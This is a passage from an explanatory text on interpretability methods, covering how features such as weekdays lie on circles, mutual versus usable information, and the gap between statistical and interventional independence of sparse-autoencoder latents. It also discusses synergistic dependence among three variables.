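| Seven weekdays on a circle, with a linear readout for each day | Yes | No | No |
| Independent on/off units x and y, and a later neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) to detect when both are on | No | Yes | No |
| Independent on/off units x and y, where the concept is "exactly one is on" and later layers ignore it | No | No | Yes |

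In the weekday example, a readout pointing at Monday gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. MI is relevant only to the first column of the table.

Chris Olah writes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that his team's earlier definition of a linear representation conflated two claims. The first was that each feature is a single direction. The second was that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. A circle is linear in the second sense but not the first. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because interpretability methods could adapt to multi-dimensional features but would need rethinking if features did not add.

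No single direction can represent a circle of weekdays, so the circle is a counterexample to the first claim, that every feature is one direction. Engels and colleagues reject this claim in their title, which says that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear". The circle can still satisfy the second claim, that features add together and scale with intensity. The model adds the point on the circle to the rest of the activation vector, and moving outwards from the centre along a ray means the same day at a greater intensity. The equation x² + y² = 1 is non-linear, but it describes which points occur, not how the feature combines with others.

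The MI can fall to zero if intensity varies enough. Suppose the angle is uniform and the intensity, independent of the angle, is distributed like the length of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian vector. The points then form a Gaussian cloud whose coordinates are independent, so the MI is zero at every rotation, even though the angle could still encode the time of day perfectly.

Curvature can also make a quantity easier to read linearly. In the embeddings that Karkada and colleagues studied, historical years lie along a rippled curve, and a linear probe (a simple readout trained on the activations) recovers the year more precisely when it is given more of the higher-frequency components. A researcher who discarded those components as noise, because the first few components already showed a clean curve, would lose some of that precision.

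### Usable information

MI measures how much an ideal observer could infer about Y from X, however much computation that takes. The next layer of a network can only perform one simple operation, so a high MI doesn't mean the layer can use the dependence.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. The messages have high MI with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code. Their alternative limits the reader to a chosen set of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes x, or no input at all, and returns a probability distribution for Y. The uncertainty that remains is

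H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−ln f[x](Y)],

and H_V(Y) is the same minimum without access to x. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, V-information equals the mutual information. Xu and colleagues also show that if V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, V-information gives the variance explained by linear regression.

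If the size of the errors is fitted rather than fixed, the information about Y that a linear predictor with Gaussian errors can use from x is I_G(ρ). This holds for any joint distribution because the best Gaussian predictions with and without x leave the same uncertainties as they would for a Gaussian pair. The raw excess is therefore the MI minus this usable information. It can be negative because a Gaussian may describe Y very poorly without x, and x then helps to correct that description.

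Computation on X alone can increase its usable information about Y, but never its MI with Y. In the earlier example, Y = X² and X is −1, 0 or 1. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped function to get a probability, gets no information about Y from X, because Y falls and then rises by the same amount as X increases. Two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(X) and ReLU(−X), which sum to |X|, and logistic regression can then determine Y from |X|. The usable information rises from zero to 0.918 bits, while the MI with Y stays at 0.918 bits.

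Usable information is also asymmetric, since Y may be easy to predict from X but not X from Y. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to whole representations and notes that a highly non-linear encoding may have high MI but low usable information.

For feature dimensions, the set of predictors V should resemble what the next part of the model can compute, such as a linear map or a small MLP. V-information is easier to estimate than MI. Xu and colleagues prove that, for simple sets of predictors with bounded losses, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The result depends on the choice of V, so a researcher has to report it. A high value shows only that a later layer could read the information, not that it does.

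### Statistical and interventional independence

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change activations and observe the effects. Two features are independent under intervention if changing one doesn't affect the concept the other represents. Recent studies have found that statistical independence is a poor predictor of independence under intervention.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on the models' activations. Correlational measures suggested that the latents were well separated. Most latents tracked no more than one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten or more latents.

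They then steered the models by setting one latent to five times its highest activation in training, and used probes on the final layer to measure how much this changed each concept. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one of the settings reported. The sum covers seven to nine other concept values, so a score of 0.25 means that the average side effect was about half the size of the intended one. The best individual latents scored above 1 in several settings.

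Two details make the gap harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues chose the latents to steer by their estimated effect on the output, not by their correlation with the concept, so the statistical and interventional results partly concern different latents. They also steered at five times the maximum, which is far outside the normal range, so side effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

Steering two latents at once had almost exactly the effect predicted by adding their separate effects, with an R² of 0.93 or higher between predicted and actual changes. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces, but additivity alone doesn't establish that, because steering twice in the same direction is also additive if the output responds linearly. The result does show that these pairs of latents hardly interacted in the network's computation, even though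 each latent affected several concepts.

Changing one latent can have side effects on another when their directions are not orthogonal. If a later layer recovers a latent's value by projecting onto its direction, raising another latent by δ changes the recovered value by δ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.3, raising one latent by 10 raises the recovered value of the other by 3, even if the two latents have an MI of zero over the dataset.

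*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives an upper limit on the resulting error in a simplified linear model. This limit grows with the average squared cosine between directions. Some overlap is unavoidable in a large dictionary. For 65,536 directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma 2 2B, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.02.

Miller and colleagues then reduced the overlap by fine-tuning an SAE of this size on mathematical text with a penalty on non-perpendicular directions. They inserted the SAE into the model and fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. To test interventions, they swapped latents for first names while the model solved word problems, and they report that the penalty made these interventions more isolated. In one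 example, the model replaced "Mike" with "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages. Because they changed the model as well as the SAE, the experiment shows that a model can work with more separable features, but it does not show that the original model had them.

None of these experiments tests whether a model uses the relation between two dependent coordinates. One test is to replace both coordinates with values taken either from a single other token, which preserves their relation, or from two different tokens, which breaks it. If the model's output is a function of one coordinate plus a function of the other, its average is the same in both conditions because it depends only on each coordinate's marginal distribution. A difference between the averages therefore shows that the model combines the coordinates in a way that is sensitive to their relation.

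This test can also mislead, because breaking the relation can create points that never occur in ordinary text, such as the centre of a circle, and the model may respond to them because they are unusual. Moving points around the circle, as in the weekday interventions, avoids that problem but always changes both coordinates at once, so the two experiments are more convincing together.

### When every pair has zero mutual information

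Three variables can be related even if every pair of them has zero MI, so low pairwise MI does not rule out a relation. Let X and Y be independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Z be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Z equals Y when X = 0 and the opposite of Y when X = 1. Either way, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so X and Z are independent. By symmetry, so are Y and Z. All three pairs therefore have zero MI, but any two of the variables determine the third.

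Measures that consider all three variables together detect this dependence. The variables' separate entropies sum to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their total correlation is 1 bit. Roberts and Yaida call such information synergistic and compare it to a key divided among three people so that any two of them together know nothing about it.

Calendar arithmetic has the same structure. Seven starting days and seven numbers of days make 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Each starting day leads to each answer exactly once, so the starting day and the correct answer have zero MI, although the starting day and the number of days together determine the answer. If a model answers every question correctly, an activation that encodes only the starting day will have zero MI with one that encodes only the answer, even if the model uses the first to compute the second.

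Exact cancellation requires balanced inputs, and sparse latents aren't balanced. If X and Y are each 1 only 10% of the time, X and Z have an MI of 0.21 bits, so a search over pairs would find their dependence. The search is more likely to miss it when the coordinates are dense or the set of prompts is carefully balanced.

Searching over triples takes much longer. A vector with 768 coordinates has about 75 million of them, and at a quarter of a second each, the estimates would take more than 200 days. Intervention is more practical when a researcher already suspects a particular computation. In the calendar example, changing the starting day while keeping the number of days fixed changes the answer to every question, even though the MI is zero.
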